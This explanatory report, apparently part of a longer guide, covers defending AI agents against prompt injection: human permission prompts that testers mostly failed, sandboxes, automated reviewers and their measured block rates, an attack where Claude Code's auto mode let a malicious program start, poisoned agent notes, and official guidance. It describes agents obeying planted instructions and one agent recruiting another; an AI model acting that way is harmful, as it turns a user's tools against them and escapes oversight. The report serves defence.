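Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier example, each of the dishonest supplier's emails had a 1.1% chance of success. A reviewer like these testers would have lowered that chance only to about 0.9%.

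These testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study in support of its own product, an automated reviewer called auto mode. Even so, 13.6% is too far from reliable checking for these limitations to explain the difference.

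Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. A prompt's contents can still mislead a person who reads it, as when Choi and colleagues' agents asked to run a command that a forged comment had recommended.

Watching the agent work may not be much better. In October 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser introduced a "Watch Mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept going on both when he switched to another application. He thinks leaving security decisions to users puts an unfair burden on them.

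### Sandboxes and automated reviewers

A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, because an agent doesn't have to ask before taking actions that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox cut prompts by 84% in internal use, according to a figure quoted by Inventive HQ. But Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of prompts is only part of the remedy.

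In an illustrative snapshot of its own use of Codex, OpenAI reports that 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. A separate agent reviewed those 720 in place of a person and approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. When companies see too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises them to adjust the sandbox's limits first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve the requests.

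Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its study. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed. Adding a typical human reviewer would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

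Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode, so the test could hardly measure how much auto mode's reviewer helped. The effect of a reviewer was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's reviewer. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

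An automated reviewer can also make things worse. In August 2026, Willison described an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated on Claude Code. Auto mode allowed the agent to start a malicious program, then blocked the agent when it detected the problem and tried to stop the program. Rehberger and Willison both recommend running unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access and no access to passwords or keys. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems.

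The manager's approval is most useful where a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. For the office assistant, these could be payments, deletions and messages to new addresses. Limiting approval to these actions might reduce the prompts she sees from a hundred a day to three. For a message, the prompt could show the full address and any attachment, taken from the mail software rather than the agent's description.

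### Recovery after an attack

The company first stops the agent and revokes its tokens. Revoking a token ends access through it but doesn't recover data that has already leaked. If the agent could read passwords or keys in the documents it opened, the company has to replace those too, as Cloudflare did after finding its own tokens in the stolen support cases.

After an attack, the company has to find out what it changed. The joint guidance recommends logging which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and says agents should have no write access to the logs. A person should approve any request to delete a log. David C adds that failed tool calls can be an early sign of an attack, because attackers usually have to refine their attempts. Watching for failed calls won't expose an attacker who has already practised on their own copy of the product.

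The guidance also recommends having a way to restore an earlier, working version of a system. It gives no procedure for cleaning an agent's saved notes, although a poisoned note can misdirect the agent for weeks after the company revokes every token.

Records of each note's origin make that cleaning much easier. Suppose the assistant has saved 60 notes since the supplier's guide to his invoicing system arrived. If each note includes its source and the session in which the assistant wrote it, the company might find and delete one note that came from the guide and four that the assistant wrote later with that note in its context. Without such records, someone has to check all 60 by hand or discard them all, including the correct note about Harlow's preferred meeting times. The records take up space, and they need their own protection because they can contain private data.

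### What official bodies advise

The US National Security Agency announced the joint guidance on 30 April (NSA, 2026), and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced it the next day (CISA, 2026). The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it.

They also tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Connecting an office assistant to a customer database would go against this advice. A July follow-up from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) leaves more room for such uses by advising organisations to start with lower-risk tasks before expanding an agent's independence and privileges.

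The agencies want companies to treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, and refer readers to work by NIST, the US standards institute, including its Zero Trust Architecture. They also want each agent to have its own identity, with its own keys and a registry entry, so that a service can refuse any agent the company hasn't listed. This helps against impostors and stolen credentials but not against prompt injection, because a registered agent can still obey a planted instruction.

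David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He warns buyers about any product that claims to stop prompt injection. SQL injection did great damage before safer defaults made it rare on websites, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if companies add language models to most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

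None of these texts binds a private company by itself. The joint guidance makes recommendations and describes its contents as general, David C's article is advice, and the Rule of Two is one company's framework. A customer could still write any of them into a contract with a supplier, which would then have to comply. Data protection laws may also require a company to keep personal data secure, whatever software it uses.

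### Public records of flaws

Security teams track new software flaws partly through CVE, a public list that gives each flaw its own number. The list can include flaws specific to AI, such as EchoLeak, which is CVE-2025-32711.

Suppliers don't always treat prompt injection this way. In November 2025, Willison reported that Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as "known issues" in Antigravity, its programming tool. Google said it was working on them, but researchers who reported them couldn't claim a reward. Users could learn about the weakness from the list, but without a reward, researchers had less reason to look for new forms of it.

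Numbered entries in public lists of flaws suit some of these problems better than others, though a few cases can't show how often such flaws are listed. EchoLeak relied on particular faults in Copilot, which Microsoft could describe and fix. But a model's general tendency to follow planted text affects many products, and no single version fixes it. Suppliers can also decide that a behaviour isn't a flaw, as ServiceNow did when one of its agents recruited another. A customer who checked only lists of flaws could miss that risk.
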